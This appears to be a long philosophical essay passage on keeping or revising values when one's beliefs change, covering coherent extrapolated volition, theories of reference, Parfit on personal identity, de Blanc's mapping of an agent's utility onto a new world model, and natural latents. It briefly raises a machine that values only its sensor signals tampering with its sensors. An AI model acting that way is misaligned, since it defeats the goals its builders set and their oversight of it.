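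However, the Hannah who had taken the pill could use the word "right" for E(n) and say, with equal consistency, that her earlier self had wanted something else. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of result. His usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. No moral argument will persuade it, and he does not think it is making a mistake, because it isn't trying to do what is right. He concludes that people should give up the idea that a valid moral argument could persuade anyone who understood it. Smith hopes to keep something close to that idea, at the risk of finding that there are no reasons at all. Yudkowsky's version is safer for Hannah but restores less of what she had, because she believed that God's law bound people who didn't care about it in the same way it bound her.

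G. E. Moore's open question argument, from the early twentieth century, raises another doubt. Hannah might know what she would want after full reflection and still wonder whether it was good. According to the argument, if "good" simply meant what she would want, she would have nothing left to wonder about. Arbital replies that two descriptions can refer to the same thing without this being obvious, and that people may need many arguments before they see it. Carnot could have wondered whether heat was motion, even though it was. The reply shows that the identity could be true, but the reason to accept it has to come from how well it preserves convictions such as those about the pill and the pie.

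### From one person to everyone

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed using the same idea, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*, to decide what a very powerful AI should do. The AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act only where those wishes agreed. He wanted to keep the programmers from making their own moral mistakes permanent.

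Yudkowsky distinguished several problems with extrapolating a person's wishes. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. A believer would probably accept at once that they wanted the box with the diamond in it, but might need years of argument to accept what they would want after losing their faith. Yudkowsky thought an AI should require more agreement before steering humanity towards a particular future than before preventing one. He also warned people not to treat each other this way. He thought that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, one should accept the friend's answer, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering.

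People of different faiths could in principle accept the same procedure. Yudkowsky imagines Islamist terrorists who are building such a machine and are honest enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what they would advise an atheist to do in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they would have to tell him to find out what he and everyone else would want if they knew more. They would then have to take the same advice, but they could confidently expect that everyone would turn out to want Islam. Yudkowsky says that if some scripture really is the source of all goodness, the procedure will discover it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. The comparison makes the procedure look a little better than it is, since the physicists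 know that there is one electron mass to find, while Yudkowsky does not assume that everybody's wishes would agree.

Where people don't agree, the AI should mostly leave things alone. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, so it should prevent that, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, and it need not choose for them. The AI would also consider how strongly people hold their wishes, so a strong wish held by a few could outweigh a weak one held by many. Arbital suggests that a minority who cared deeply about animals could protect them this way if most people had no strong desire to hurt them.

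In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a serious criticism of one way to combine people's wishes. It came from Thomas Cederborg and concerned a bargaining scheme that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested, in which everyone starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven counts as 1, the starting position is worth

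0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everyone else. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the scheme, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, perhaps including himself, was not clever enough to carry out the proposal.

Arbital now recommends it only for a later stage, after people have built a more limited AI and used it to escape immediate danger. Even if the machine worked, Yudkowsky did not want people to treat it as a god. He wrote that it would have no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match its conclusions. He also thought people should keep working out their philosophies for themselves, because if they only ever asked the machine, it would have no other way of thinking to extrapolate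 and could not give them an answer.

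## Did the thing never exist, or was it only different from what people thought?

Whether to keep a value or give it up seems to depend on whether people have learned that its object never existed or only that they had misdescribed it. Someone who valued warmth can go on valuing it, because heat exists and only its description has changed. Someone who feared witches should stop, because there never were any. Zoologists kept the word "whale" after finding that whales are not fish, whereas physicists dropped "caloric" after finding that the fluid it named did not exist. If some fact always settled which kind of discovery people had made, they would only need to find that fact for God, free will or the self.

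But people had been badly wrong about whales too. Someone could have announced that there are no whales, because a whale is by definition an enormous fish. Someone else could have said that caloric exists after all and is the motion of particles. Philosophers have turned to theories of reference, which explain how words pick things out, to show why either announcement would have been a mistake.

### Two theories of what a word picks out

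According to the descriptive theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description people associate with it, or at least the most important parts of that description. If nothing fits, as with "witch", the word refers to nothing.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed a causal-historical theory of reference. On this theory, someone first applies a word to a particular thing or sample, and other people learn the word and keep using it for the same thing. They can be wrong about almost everything they believe about that thing and still be talking about it. Early sailors presumably used the word "whale" for the animals they saw, so it still referred to those animals when zoologists reclassified them as mammals.

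McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, retells Putnam's best-known example, in which cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. If being an animal is an essential part of the description of a cat, the descriptive theory implies that there are no cats. Putnam thought people should say instead that cats exist and are robots. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, quote Kripke's remark that biblical scholars generally think Jonah existed, although they think nearly everything in the story about him is false. The descriptive theory implies that if the story is false, Jonah did not exist.

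The causal theory can also give odd results. Witch hunters applied the word "witch" to real women, so on a simple version of the theory the word referred to those women, and witches existed but had no magical powers. It seems better to say, as Derek Parfit does in *The Unimportance of Identity*, that there were no witches, "only persecuted women".

Perhaps words differ in how they refer. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue from experiments that a single word for a natural kind can shift between the two readings, depending on the conversation. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) examined how people used such a word, not just their intuitions about what it referred to. It found signs of both kinds of reference and concludes that some words are probably descriptive, some causal, some ambiguous and some a mixture. This is evidence about the names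 of species, but it doesn't settle how people use "God" or "self".

### Stich's doubt that any fact decides

The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that beliefs may not exist. People explain each other's behaviour by what they believe and want, and he thought this everyday theory was badly mistaken. If a belief is whatever fits the theory, and nothing does, then nobody has beliefs. *Free Will Eliminativism* (Caruso, 2015) quotes William Lycan's 1988 reply that he would happily give up large parts of the everyday theory and conclude only that people had been wrong about beliefs. Stich and Lycan could have agreed on every fact about the brain and still disagreed about whether anyone believes anything. Philosophers have similar disputes about race, which *Of Witches and White Folks* (Wodak, 2021) describes as being about whether talk of race is like talk of witches.

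In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich turned against his own argument because it relied on a descriptive theory of reference, and he no longer saw how anyone could show that theory was right. Words are connected to the world in many ways. The word "belief" is connected in one way to whatever fits the everyday theory of belief, and in another to whatever people were dealing with when they began to use the word. Stich worried that there might be no fact about which of these connections is reference. If so, there may also be no fact about whether scientists would have discovered that beliefs don't exist or that beliefs are not what people thought.

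Stich's worry is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a value because its object was "only misdescribed". If he is right, that reason may reflect only a habit of speech. Often, though, people can decide what to value without settling what the word refers to. Suppose people first used the name "Thor" for whatever made thunder. A simple causal theory would then imply that Thor exists and is an electrical discharge. A worshipper who accepted this would still have no reason to make sacrifices to him, because the sacrifices were for someone who could hear and help. Conversely, if philosophers decided that, strictly speaking, there were no whales, a person who loved watching whales would still have the same animals to watch.

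So it is usually more helpful to ask what people valued about the thing, and whether anything real has that feature. This is close to Joyce's question about what a concept was for. The answer isn't always clear, because people may never have needed to separate the features they valued. The worshipper, for example, may have both admired the storm's power and hoped for help.

### Nichols on free will

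Shaun Nichols applied the idea of ambiguous reference to free will. He relies partly on studies in which most participants say that people in a universe where earlier events determine everything do not have free will. If our own choices are determined, the ordinary idea of free will contains a serious error. Galen Strawson concludes that free will doesn't exist, while Manuel Vargas concludes that it exists but isn't what people thought. Nichols thinks both are right because they use the term differently. Strawson uses it for whatever fits the ordinary description, and nothing does, while Vargas uses it for an ability that people have always had but misunderstood.

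Since neither usage is a mistake, Nichols suggests people might let their practical interests decide which to adopt. McCormick describes some of these interests. People who want to drop the idea of free will often worry about harming offenders who don't deserve it, while people who want to keep it are often more concerned with victims. She thinks concern for victims should come first, and that this favours keeping the idea of free will.

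Nichols's proposal makes the dispute look easier to settle than it is. *Why we should(n't) be discretionists about free will* challenges the claims that both sides can speak truly and that their different interests dissolve the disagreement. If Strawson and Vargas sat on the same jury, they could agree that they used "free will" in different senses and still disagree about whether the defendant deserved to suffer. Someone who cares deeply about desert also has a practical interest in it, but counting that interest would assume that the value is worth keeping. They would do better to rely on interests that are not in doubt, such as protecting other people from violence.

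Caruso objects that free will doesn't exist even on the causal theory. People could not point at free will as they could at a whale, so he thinks they probably introduced the idea because of what it feels like to choose. He asks us to imagine people who respond to reasons as well as we do but always feel as if their actions come from somewhere else, as people sometimes do when their hands spell out words on a Ouija board. Such people would probably never have come up with the idea of free will. Caruso thinks that choosing feels undetermined and that this feeling is misleading, so the idea refers to nothing.

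His last step seems too quick. Whales' resemblance to fish misled the people who named them, but the name still referred to whales. A misleading feeling of freedom could similarly have drawn people's attention to a real ability to weigh reasons. Caruso doubts that people long before modern science had anything so specific in mind. He may be right, but nobody has a record of the first use of the idea, and it is hard to see how a judge could use a guess about it to decide whom to punish.

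### Parfit's account of the self

Philosophers debating the self can agree that the valued thing exists and still disagree about whether to keep valuing it. Parfit (1987) summarised his work on the subject in *A Response*, claiming that most people have strong but false beliefs about what their own continued existence involves, and that giving up those beliefs might change some of their emotions and moral principles.

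The false belief is roughly that each person is something beyond a body and a mind's history, such as a soul. Parfit thought this could have been true but saw no good evidence for it. According to his reductionism about persons, being a person involves nothing more than a body and a connected series of mental and physical events. He did not conclude from this that persons do not exist. Similarly, France exists even though a nation consists only of people living together on some territory.

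Parfit imagined surgeons replacing some of his cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. If they replaced none, he would wake up afterwards. If they replaced all of them, many people would say that the patient who woke up was only a copy. If they replaced half, people tend to think there must still be an answer, because either Parfit would wake up or he wouldn't. There might be an answer if he had a soul. Without souls, Parfit thought, somebody who knew exactly which cells the surgeons would replace, and what the patient would remember, would have nothing left to find out. Asking whether the patient was still Parfit would be like asking whether a stereo with half its parts replaced was still the same stereo.

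Parfit's best-known case involves dividing a brain. Some people have survived losing the use of half their brain, so suppose that surgeons destroy half of Parfit's and transplant the other half into a body just like his. He seems to survive. Now suppose that they transplant both halves, into two such bodies, and two people wake up who each seem to remember his life. He cannot be both, because they are two different people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. So he is apparently neither, and in that sense he has ceased to exist. Yet he is related to each of them just as he was to the single survivor of the first operation. Parfit concluded that nothing important is missing, and therefore that identity is not what matters in survival.

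Parfit compared this to a community in which every child has a twin, and children who lose their twin suffer lasting damage. Parents there think having a twin is very important. When the first triplets are born, the parents might be alarmed that none of them has a twin, but they would be silly to grieve, because what each child needed was a sibling. In the same way, he thought that what people need is at least one future person who has enough of their brain and whose memories, intentions and character continue their own.

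One way to resist the division argument is to count people differently. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) traces to David Lewis the view that the two patients shared one body before the operation, so neither ceased to exist. This view preserves the claim that identity matters, but it also implies that the number of people in a room today can depend on what a surgeon does next year.

### The argument from below

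Parfit had a second argument, which does not depend on brains being divisible:

1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts, such as physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can have rational or moral importance.
3. Therefore personal identity cannot have such importance, and only the facts in which it consists can.

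Suppose a patient's brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons could replace them in a hundred operations, each removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting healthy duplicates. Or they could remove all the old cells first and then insert all the duplicates. The patient ends up with the same new cells either way. But if a person survives only as long as their brain does, the patient survives the first treatment and dies in the second. Parfit thought the order of removal and insertion could not matter in itself. Since the patient's death in the second treatment consists only in that difference of order, he concluded that this death does not matter either.

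The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that the second premise would make everything worthless:

1. If one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can matter.
2. Every fact just consists in facts about fundamental particles.
3. Facts about fundamental particles do not matter in themselves.
4. Therefore nothing matters.

Johnston thought this conclusion was absurd and rejected the first premise behind it, which is also the second premise of Parfit's argument. He proposed to argue from above instead. A painting can be valuable for its own sake although its paint and canvas are valuable only as parts of it. Likewise, the order in which surgeons replace brain cells matters a great deal if one order keeps the patient alive, even though the order may seem trivial. People who still value warmth after learning about particles reason in the same way.

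Kowalczyk gives another example of arguing from above. Suppose that pain turns out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, and that other fibres differ from them mainly in having an insulating coating. Nobody would have thought a nerve's coating was important before this discovery, but people would then conclude that it was, because it marked the difference between being in pain and not. So if something seems trivial when considered alone, that is weak evidence that it is trivial.

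### Copses and particles

Parfit answered by narrowing his second premise to cases where the connection between the two facts is conceptual. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill and then learn that there is a copse there, you learn only that people can call such a group of trees a copse. It would be strange to care about the copse but not about the trees. Parfit thought facts about identity were like this. Someone who knew everything about the continuity of a patient's body and mind, and understood the word "person", would learn nothing more by asking whether the patient had survived.

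Particles are different, because someone could know how every particle in a woman's body moved, and understand all the relevant words, without being able to work out whether she was in love. They would also need chemistry, biology and psychology. The narrower premise therefore doesn't imply that only particles could matter, and Johnston's objection no longer applies to it.

Parfit also gave a reason to accept the narrower premise. A patient who asks whether a treatment will be painful wants to know what will happen. But a passenger who is always seasick when crossing the Channel already knows what will happen, even if they wonder whether seasickness counts as pain. It would be irrational for the passenger to dread the crossing more on learning that the word "pain" applies. Parfit thought people make the same mistake when they know all about their future body and mind but still worry whether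 the future person will be them.

According to Hidalgo's *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* (2024), Johnston answers that nobody can establish reductionism about persons just by thinking about concepts. Parfit himself said that good evidence of reincarnation would have supported the existence of souls. If evidence about the world helps to determine what persons are, the connection between identity and continuity is not purely conceptual, and the narrower premise does not apply to it. Hidalgo thinks this answer succeeds.

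Parfit may have more to say than Hidalgo allows. People might once have believed that a spirit lived in every copse. Showing that there were no such spirits would take evidence, but once people stopped believing in them, a copse would still be just some trees. Parfit could likewise say that evidence rules out souls, and that only a question about words is left after that.

Kowalczyk raises a different difficulty, that the facts about bodily and mental continuity seem compatible with there being no lasting persons. If so, some further principle must connect continuity with persons, and it cannot just be a rule of language, because adopting a word does not bring things into existence. Parfit would presumably reply that a person is not an extra thing that anyone had to bring into existence. The two sides disagree about what it means for one thing to "just consist in" another, and neither the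 division case nor the copse example settles that.

### A Buddhist defence of reductionism

Hidalgo wants to keep Parfit's conclusion without relying on the premise that Johnston attacked. He draws on Mark Siderits's interpretation of Buddhist philosophy, which other scholars dispute. It distinguishes ultimate truths, which describe the world without convenient fictions, from conventional truths, which use such fictions but reliably help people to act successfully. On this view, it is conventionally true that persons exist, but ultimately there are no persons, because nothing that has parts is ultimately real.

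The argument against the existence of things with parts begins with the claim that a whole cannot be identical with its parts, because it is one thing and they are many. But if the whole is distinct from its parts, it seems to contribute nothing, since all its properties come from them. Hidalgo concludes that there is no reason to believe in wholes. A critic could accept that a chariot is nothing in addition to its assembled wheels, axle and frame, and still think that the chariot exists.

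Hidalgo then argues that people have only practical reasons for choosing one convention over another. They explain disease by germs rather than by an imbalance of bodily fluids because this helps them treat the sick. They think of themselves as lasting persons because this makes them look after their health and save for old age, and because holding each other responsible discourages crime. So personal identity matters only as a means to other things, chiefly reducing suffering. Johnston's objection does not apply to this argument, because Hidalgo never says that persons consist of something else. On his view, nothing ultimately consists of anything else, and only the simplest elements of the world exist.

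Johnston could still ask why those elements should matter. Hidalgo replies that some of them are feelings, and that pleasure and pain matter in themselves. He asks the reader to imagine keeping their friends, knowledge and achievements but never feeling pleasure again. Nearly everyone would think such a life had become much worse. Buddhist texts often warn against pleasure, but Hidalgo suggests they may do so because craving pleasure causes suffering, which is compatible with pleasure being good in itself.

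This reply depends on feelings being among the simplest elements. As Wei Dai pointed out, a physicist's inventory of particles doesn't include pain. If a pain consists of many nerve cells firing, it has parts, and by Hidalgo's rule it is not ultimately real. He would then be close to the nihilism he wanted to avoid, so he has to defend the view that the unpleasantness of a toothache is as basic as anything in physics. Some philosophers of mind hold a similar view, but it is a much larger commitment than Parfit's.

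The view would also change more of what people value. Duties to keep promises, respect rights or favour one's own children all seem to be owed to or by particular persons. Hidalgo thinks that if there are ultimately no persons, the only basic reasons left are to reduce suffering and promote happiness, no matter whose they are. People could still keep their promises, but only because doing so generally makes lives go better. Hidalgo claims only that Buddhist reductionism avoids Johnston's objections better than Parfit's version does, and he accepts that it may have other serious problems.

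### What follows for valuing one's own survival

To show that identity doesn't matter in itself, Parfit has to defend the claim that facts about identity are merely conceptual once we know about bodies and minds, while Johnston has to show that identity can matter even though each fact it consists in seems trivial. Johnston wrote in *Reasons and reductionism* (1992) that if our deepest concerns withstand criticism, the boundaries they follow are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets". His view resembles P. F. Strawson's defence of resentment, since both philosophers think that an ordinary concern can be reasonable without support from a soul or an uncaused will. Johnston's view leaves open what to do if a concern fails under criticism, and Parfit offered his cases as such criticism.

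Johnston's own views have also changed. Hidalgo notes that in *Surviving Death* (2010) Johnston denied that there are lasting selves but still held that personal identity matters. In a later article, Johnston rejects the idea that mental events are nothing over and above events in the brain. This need not conflict with Parfit's reductionism, which is about persons and allows for non-physical experiences, but it weakens Johnston's earlier objection, which assumed that every fact consists in facts about particles.

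Parfit thought that his view should make death seem less bad. After he died, there would still be experiences, but none would be connected in certain ways to his present ones, and he asked whether that could matter very much. Hidalgo adds that the dead can still influence later experiences, for instance when someone remembers their advice. By Parfit's own standard, this should offer little comfort, because remembered advice is a very small part of what connects a woman today with herself tomorrow, and death ends nearly all the rest. She can accept reductionism and still want to live, because she wants to finish her work and see her children grow up. A study of Tibetan monastics also gives reason to doubt that believing reductionism calms people in practice.

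In everyday life the three views mostly lead to the same choices, such as going to the dentist. They differ more in the case of a man who expects to develop severe dementia and wonders how much to save for his care. On Johnston's view, if the patient will still be him, he has the same kind of reason to care about that patient as about himself next week. On Parfit's view, his special concern for the patient could reasonably weaken as the patient's memories and character become less like his own, although he should still care about the patient as he would about anyone else. On Hidalgo's view, the patient's suffering matters just as much whether or not the patient is him, and a stranger's suffering matters equally.

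## Does the old value fix what to value in the new picture?

Parfit, Johnston and Hidalgo argue by inventing cases and asking what seems right. Some writers have looked for something closer to a calculation. Suppose we knew exactly how much a person valued each state of the world under the old picture, and had full descriptions of both pictures. Could we work out from that what the person should value now?

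The formula for a rescue, V(w) = U(m(w)), also requires the map m from the new picture to the old terms. For heat, physicists supplied the map. In his 2011 paper on artificial agents, de Blanc proposed a way to calculate the map when nobody has supplied it. He was thinking of programmers who give a machine a goal in terms they understand and then let the machine replace its picture of the world with a better one.

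### De Blanc's corridor

In de Blanc's models, the world is always in one of a fixed number of states, which the agent cannot see directly. After each action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent's sensors receive a signal that depends on that state. Let T(x) be the table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and let A be the table of probabilities for each signal in each state. The old model has tables T₀(x) and A₀, and the new one has T₁(x) and A₁. The agent's utility function U assigns values only to the old states.

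De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The match may be uncertain, so φ(o | w) is the probability with which the new state w counts as the old state o. The value of a new state is then the average

V(w) = Σ φ(o | w) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the old states.

To choose φ, he adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and tries to make each model able to stand in for the other. The agent should be able to take a new state, translate it into old terms, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated models should predict the same signals. De Blanc measures each mismatch by D(P ‖ Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities Q match the probabilities P and grows as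 they get worse at approximating them. He picks the two maps that minimise the total:

Σ D(T₁(x) ‖ ψT₀(x)φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀(x) ‖ φT₁(x)ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The sums run over the possible actions. An expression such as ψT₀(x)φ reads from right to left: translate, predict, translate back.

His example is an agent that believes its corridor is four squares long. It can step left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end, so the four squares are worth 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a computer search ten times from random starting points. The best map matched the two ends with the old ends, and the second and fourth squares with the old second and third. It split the middle square almost evenly, with probability 0.503 for the old second square and 0.496 for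 the old third. The five squares are therefore worth 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

The answer is less satisfying if the agent had valued only the second of the four squares. The same map makes the second of the five squares worth 1 and the middle one worth about 0.5, so the agent goes to the second. That is the correct choice if it liked the old square for being one step from the left wall. But the old square was also two steps from the right wall, and if the agent liked it for that reason, it should now go to the middle. In the four-square corridor, both preferences favored the same square, so U was the same list of numbers for both. No way of calculating V from U and the two models can therefore be right for both preferences.

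De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a fixed number of states, it is too slow for large ones, and it assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. His search also settled on different maps in different runs. The total gives a reason to prefer one of them, but two maps can tie. Suppose two old states behave identically and produce the same signals, but the agent values only one of them, as it might with a friend who is happy and a friend who is perfectly pretending to be. Swapping the two in the map leaves the total unchanged but reverses what the agent will pursue.

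### Caring about the happiness of ghosts

An agent could avoid all this by valuing only the signals it receives, since its sensors stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because people build machines to change the world, and a machine that valued only its signals might tamper with its sensors. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) makes a similar point about people, who care about things they infer and may never observe. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

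Wentworth then imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and would not settle for thinking that they are. What would satisfy this person if there are no ghosts? In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that people infer without observing it. From the inside, Wentworth says, such a variable feels like a pointer to something in the world, and the problem is to find out what, if anything, it points to. This is fairly easy for trees. They form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and anyone who examines one learns something about the others, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could discover them. The concept of a ghost probably points to nothing.

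De Blanc does not discuss ghosts, but his rule gives an answer. Suppose a woman thinks that the ghost in her house is either content or restless, and that she cannot tell which. Lighting a lamp makes it content, and doing nothing leaves it as it was. A content ghost is worth 1 to her and a restless one 0. Then she accepts that the house is empty whatever she does. The map has to describe the empty house in old terms, as a content ghost with probability p and a restless one with probability 1 − p. In her old model there are four combinations of an action and a starting mood, and three of them end with a content ghost. The only part of de Blanc's total that depends on p is

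−3 ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 3/4. The empty house is therefore worth 0.75. If she had listed lighting a candle as another action with the same effect as the lamp, five combinations out of six would have ended well, and the house would have been worth about 0.83.

How much she minds an empty house should not depend on how many kinds of light she owns. A better formula can't fix this, because her original numbers fit two different wishes. She may have wanted no ghost to be unhappy, which an empty house satisfies completely, so it is worth 1. Or she may have wanted there to be a happy ghost, perhaps for company, in which case an empty house is worth 0. She had no reason to notice the difference as long as she believed in exactly one ghost.

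A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* compared it with de Blanc's paper and suggested instead that the agent permanently keep one loosely specified picture of the world, state its values in terms of that picture, and consider only theories that come with a map back to it. Its values would then always have something to apply to. But for the woman in the house, the permanent picture would need to include a house with no ghost in it, and she would have to decide in advance how much to value such a house.

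### Concepts that survive a change of theory

If some concepts were certain to have a counterpart in any later theory, people who built their values on those concepts would be safer than people who valued caloric. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about which concepts these are. It considers two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with quite different concepts. Each observer's concept must account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that once you know the concept's value, you learn nothing more about one part by observing the other. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that Bob could work out her concept, Λ, from his.

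The answer is that Λ must meet two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The first requires Λ to account for the whole connection. The second requires that Λ can be worked out from either part of the world alone. The temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container comes close to meeting both. Measuring any small region gives the same temperature, and once you know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one region give you practically no information about those in a distant one.

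The conditions are sufficient because, if both regions reveal the temperature, it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's concept has to contain everything they have in common. They are also necessary, because Bob might use a clumsy concept, such as a complete description of the first region. That concept accounts for the connection, since someone who already knows everything about the first region has nothing more to learn from it. So Alice can be sure that Bob could work out her concept only if the first region alone reveals it. The same argument applies to the second region.

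The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one example, someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch nearly always reveals the result of the first, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can therefore work out the result to within about 0.12 bits.

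This helps explain why warmth was an easy case. Temperature survived the change of theory that discarded caloric, and a scientist who believed in caloric could in principle have checked that temperature met the two conditions. However, Wentworth and Lorell note that for many pairs of observations, no concept meets both. The guarantee also covers only observations that the old theory predicted correctly, and people often drop a concept because its predictions failed.

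Even a perfect counterpart may not be worth valuing. Suppose the woman had thought that a restless ghost made the attic creak and sent a draught through the kitchen, and that a content one did neither. Either sign would reveal the ghost's mood, and the mood would fully explain why the two signs went together. She then learns that the wind causes both. The theorem guarantees that she can translate her old concept, so "the ghost is restless" becomes "it is windy". On a still night, she has the quiet attic and draught-free kitchen she expected from a content ghost, but she wanted somebody to be happy, and nobody is there. If the ghost's mood had left no trace, it would have failed the second condition, and the theorem would not have guaranteed a translation. Either way, she has to decide whether she valued whatever explained the noises or the person she imagined behind them.

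### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Sometimes a new picture contains things that have no old counterpart. Economists and philosophers who study decisions call the discovery of such possibilities "growing awareness". *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) gives the example of Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but could not have considered that he might find a new continent.

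Karni and Vierø's rule for beliefs is that a discovery should leave the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Suppose Columbus gave probability 0.6 to reaching India, 0.3 to turning back and 0.1 to sinking. If he then came to give probability 0.5 to finding a new continent, the other three would fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which keeps them in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. The rule does not determine the 0.5. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory, which describes how people should revise probabilities given evidence, doesn't determine anyone's starting probabilities either.

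They treat values in a similar way. One of their axioms requires a person to rank gambles among the old outcomes exactly as before. The old values therefore fix the new utility function on the old outcomes, but the axioms place no limit on how good or bad a new outcome may be. If Columbus preferred reaching India to turning back, he must still prefer it, but he may regard a new continent as the best thing that could happen to him or as a disaster.

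They probably should not settle even that. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples to the rule about beliefs. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You can now rationally think an affair less likely, compared with their simply being warm friends, than you did before. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that a new idea can change how a person understands the old ones, so there is no general way to separate the beliefs a discovery affects from those it leaves alone.

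The same thing can happen to values. Someone who has always preferred a roast dinner to a plain one may change their mind when they first realise that animals suffer. A defender of Karni and Vierø could say that a dinner for which an animal suffered is a new outcome, so the ranking of the old outcomes has not changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider the corresponding defence of the rule about beliefs and find it ad hoc. Defending the axiom about values this way would also make it nearly empty, because any change in preference could count as the discovery of a new outcome.

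Other writers have loosened the theory. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that philosophers need an account of how people revise their list of possibilities before they can say how beliefs should extend to the new list. Schipper (2025) shows that a discovery may lead people who are slightly unsure of their starting probabilities to drop them and adopt a different set. He suggests that this may suit experiences that transform a person. Losing a faith may be one of them, in which case there is less reason to expect the old rankings to survive.

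### A believer who ranks God above everything else

Hannah, the believer who thought her duties were God's commands, also cared about other things, which could guide her choices when she lost her faith. Suppose instead that she had ranked obeying God strictly above everything else. She would compare any two choices by how likely each was to obey God, and consider comfort, friendship or her brother only to break a tie.

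Even if her faith weakened until she thought there was only one chance in a billion that God existed and had forbidden work on the Sabbath, resting would still be slightly more likely to be obedient than working. She would have to rest, however much this harmed her or her family. Her other values would begin to count only when the probability reached exactly zero, and ordinary evidence hardly ever brings a probability that low. Believers often break what they take to be God's commands, so few of them can have had this ranking, even if they say they do.

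Karni and Vierø exclude a strict ranking of obedience above prosperity from the start. They assume that if a person prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, then she prefers some gamble between the first and third to having the second for certain. If Hannah prefers obedience with prosperity to obedience with poverty, and either to disobedience, she would have to accept some small risk of disobeying God in return for a good chance of prosperity. With a strict ranking, she would refuse every such risk.

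Their theory does apply if obedience has a very large but limited weight, say 1,000 points against at most 1 for everything else. When Hannah learns that nothing she does can please God, she drops the outcomes in which he is pleased and ranks the rest as she always did. Valenzuela-Stookey extends the theory to cases where discovering a new outcome rules out states that a person had thought possible, which comes closer to discarding a concept. But the result depends on how Hannah had described the outcomes. If she had thought of her neighbour's company and God's pleasure as two separate goods, the company keeps its small value, which now matters a great deal. If she had only ever thought of visiting her neighbour as God commands, a visit in a world without God is a new outcome, and the theory leaves its value open.

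De Blanc's method would have Hannah keep the Sabbath as strictly as ever. In her old picture, God approved when she rested on the Sabbath and was displeased when she worked, and she noticed no other difference between a world with God and a world without him. In her new picture, resting and working still have the same effects on everything she can observe. De Blanc requires that when two models have the same structure, the map should match them state for state, whatever the states are called, so resting inherits all the value of pleasing God. Some former believers might welcome this and say that they try to live as God would have wanted if he had existed. To most, the method would seem to have discarded the one thing they cared about, because it treated "God is pleased" as a mere name.

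The theorem about stable concepts might give Hannah something in between. Suppose she had thought God's will explained why people in distant countries, who had never met, all condemned murder. Whatever really explains their agreement, perhaps the needs that all people share, would then be a candidate for what "God forbids it" had meant. This could preserve the ban on murder and probably the duty to keep promises, but it would not preserve the Sabbath, since many countries have never observed one. If Hannah had obeyed because she trusted God to know what was good for people, she might accept this as most of what she wanted. If she had obeyed because he was God, it would give her no reason to obey. Obedience came first in her ranking in both cases, so she cannot tell from the ranking alone why she had obeyed.

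## What people's first reactions show about their values

Hannah might learn more about why she obeyed God from how she feels when she loses her faith than from her ranking. If she mainly misses trusting someone who knew best, she probably obeyed for the guidance. If she mostly feels relief, obedience may have mattered less to her than she used to say. But her feelings may be left over from her upbringing, or she may be too frightened in the first months to learn much from them.

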